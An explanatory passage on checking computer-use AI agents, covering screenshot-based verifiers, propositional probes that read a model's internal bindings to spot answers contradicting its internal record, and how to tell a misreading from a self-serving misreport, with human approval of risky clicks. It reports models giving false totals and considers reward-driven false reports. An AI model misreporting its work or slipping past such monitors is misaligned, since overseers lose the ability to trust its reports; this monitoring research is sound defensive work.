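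Judges can also be biased in how they use images. According to *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), large commercial models tend to follow a suggestion in the question when the visual evidence is inconclusive. Their accuracy fell only slightly when up to 75% of that evidence was hidden, so they were often not relying on it. A judge asked "Did the agent pay the approved invoice?" is probably open to the same bias if the screenshot is hard to read, because both the question and the agent's closing message suggest "yes".

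Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, address this by scoring each requirement twice, with and without the relevant screenshots. A difference between the scores can expose a claim that the screenshots don't support. Their full system wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed web tasks, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. It agreed with human reviewers about as often as they agreed with one another. But human labels were the standard, so a verdict would count as correct if both the system and the reviewers missed a misread row.

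### Reading the pairings from inside a model

If a model's internal states contained a readable list of who has which property, a monitor could compare that list with the model's answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a monitor for a 13-billion-parameter text model in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Each test passage gave the country, job and favourite food of two people.

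The method relies on binding IDs, the matching vectors that a model adds to its states for words that belong together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reported these vectors. The probe first uses simple classifiers to find the names, countries, jobs and foods in the passage. It then assigns each country, job or food to the name with the most similar binding vector.

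To compare binding vectors, the team had to find which directions in the model's states carry them. They took a passage about two people and moved both binding vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of changes, *x* to a name's state and *y* to a country's, that together restored the right answer. If *F(x, y)* is the probability of the right answer after both changes, the useful directions come from its mixed second derivative:

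*H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ F(x, y)*

When the team exchanged only the parts of the states along the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions, the model swapped two people's countries.

The table compares the probe with simply asking the model. The score is the number of facts in both the true list and the reported list, divided by the number in either. If a report on six facts swaps the two countries, four facts are in both lists and eight are in either, so the score is 0.5.

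| Passage | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple English, with an inserted order to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same order | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last three rows, the model's answers were wrong while its internal record stayed mostly right. But the probe got all six facts right in only 55% of the ordinary short stories and 26% of the Spanish ones, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the probe's reading differed from the model's answer would raise many false alarms.

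The probe also works only with fixed lists of names and properties, and it became noisy with three people. Another difficulty is that real tasks change as they proceed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B does not keep a complete record of which object is in which box in its final state, so a monitor might have to collect the facts from many places.

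Research on images has produced some of the necessary parts. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes a probe that predicts whether two image patches belong to the same object. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that an object's colour is easier to read at the object's own token in VLMs than in related text-only models. Assouel and colleagues found position IDs that could link an object's features, and in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), amplifying similar signals corrected binding failures in natural images. None of this work produces a checked list of facts from a picture, such as "Mercer's invoice is disputed". The logit lens can reveal which sounds a model has registered, but this doesn't establish who or what made them.

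Even a perfect probe would read only what the model has represented. If the agent has bound "approved" to Mercer, the probe will return that error. Feng and colleagues saw a version of this with gender stereotypes, which affected their probe, though less than they affected the model's answers. A probe could help show whether the agent misread the screen or misreported what it read, but it can't replace checking against the screen.

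### Misreading or misreporting

An agent that wrongly reports Mercer's invoice as approved may have misread the screen, or it may have read it correctly and reported it wrongly. Shi and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind when they asked GPT-6.1 to list every shape in a crowded picture and then state the total for each type. It listed all 173 shapes correctly, but its totals added up to 188. Across 50 such pictures, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists and gave wrong totals after 19 of them. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists (counting its "diamonds" as squares) and gave wrong totals after all of them.

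These false reports were avoidable, because the correct information was in the same response. The models probably just tally long lists badly, and nothing suggests that they meant to mislead anyone. Finding the correct information inside a model, as Selvakumar and colleagues did when they decoded suppressed sounds, is even weaker evidence of intent to mislead, because the model may be unable to use that information in its answer.

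Before calling a report dishonest, we would want evidence that it depends on what the agent gains from it. A tester could keep the screenshot fixed and change which answer earns the agent credit. A self-serving report should change with the reward, while a misreading should stay the same. The tester would also need to ask for each invoice's status several times, in fresh sessions and in neutral words, since a leading question can change an answer even when the agent isn't seeking the reward.

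The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When a program counted the entries in the models' lists and ignored the stated totals, the counting error fell by 84% for GPT-6.1 and 71% for Sonnet 5.5. On aerial photographs, where the lists themselves missed objects, the same step did not reduce GPT-6.1's error and cut Sonnet 5.5's by only 13.5%. Correcting a misreading requires a better view or another source. Enlarging the relevant part of the screen reduced wrong clicks by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Sonnet 5.5, though it made no significant difference to GPT-6.1. Training a model to be more candid won't help it match a status to the right row, but if it makes false claims because they earn rewards, developers need to change what they reward and check its claims against the outcome.

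### What to keep and what to show

A reviewer can't find a misreading in the agent's own summary, so the system should save the screenshots, video and sound, both in their original form and exactly as the model received them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, shrinking crops of the screen lowered Sonnet 5.5's click accuracy by 9 percentage points. A reviewer with only the sharp original might wonder how the model missed a legible label. Saving these files takes storage space and risks keeping private material.

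**Source labels.** Hua and colleagues warn that a model may struggle to separate kinds of input that people name differently, such as "text" and "document", so the surrounding software should record where each item came from. VeriCUA's software does this for every check and rejects any finding that cites a check it never ran. It also separates evidence of the outcome, such as a saved file, from the agent's claims, which can't establish success by themselves. These labels won't correct a misread row, but they prevent the agent's account of it from being counted as separate evidence.

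**Interface data.** Many programs supply a structured description of their buttons, labels and table cells for screen readers. Before a click, the software could look up the element at the click's coordinates and find, for example, that it is the "Pay" button in a row marked "disputed". Comparing this with the agent's stated target would catch mismatches that the two-part click check misses. I think this is the most useful of these measures where the data is good, but some programs describe their windows poorly or not at all, and a hostile web page can supply false labels. Ordinary video has no equivalent data, although recording each meeting participant on a separate audio channel would show who spoke.

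The manager should see the actual target: Mercer's row, taken directly from the live display, with the button highlighted and the status visible. If the approval message contains only the agent's description, the manager is approving the agent's reading of the screen. Liu and colleagues object to letting the agent's model approve its own clicks for the same reason.

People who have to approve every click will probably stop looking closely. In the GPT-6.1 example, sending them only the clicks on which two models disagree would leave about one click in seven to review, but 9 of the 23 wrong clicks would go ahead unreviewed. Payments, deletions and other steps that are hard to undo should go to a person even when the models agree.
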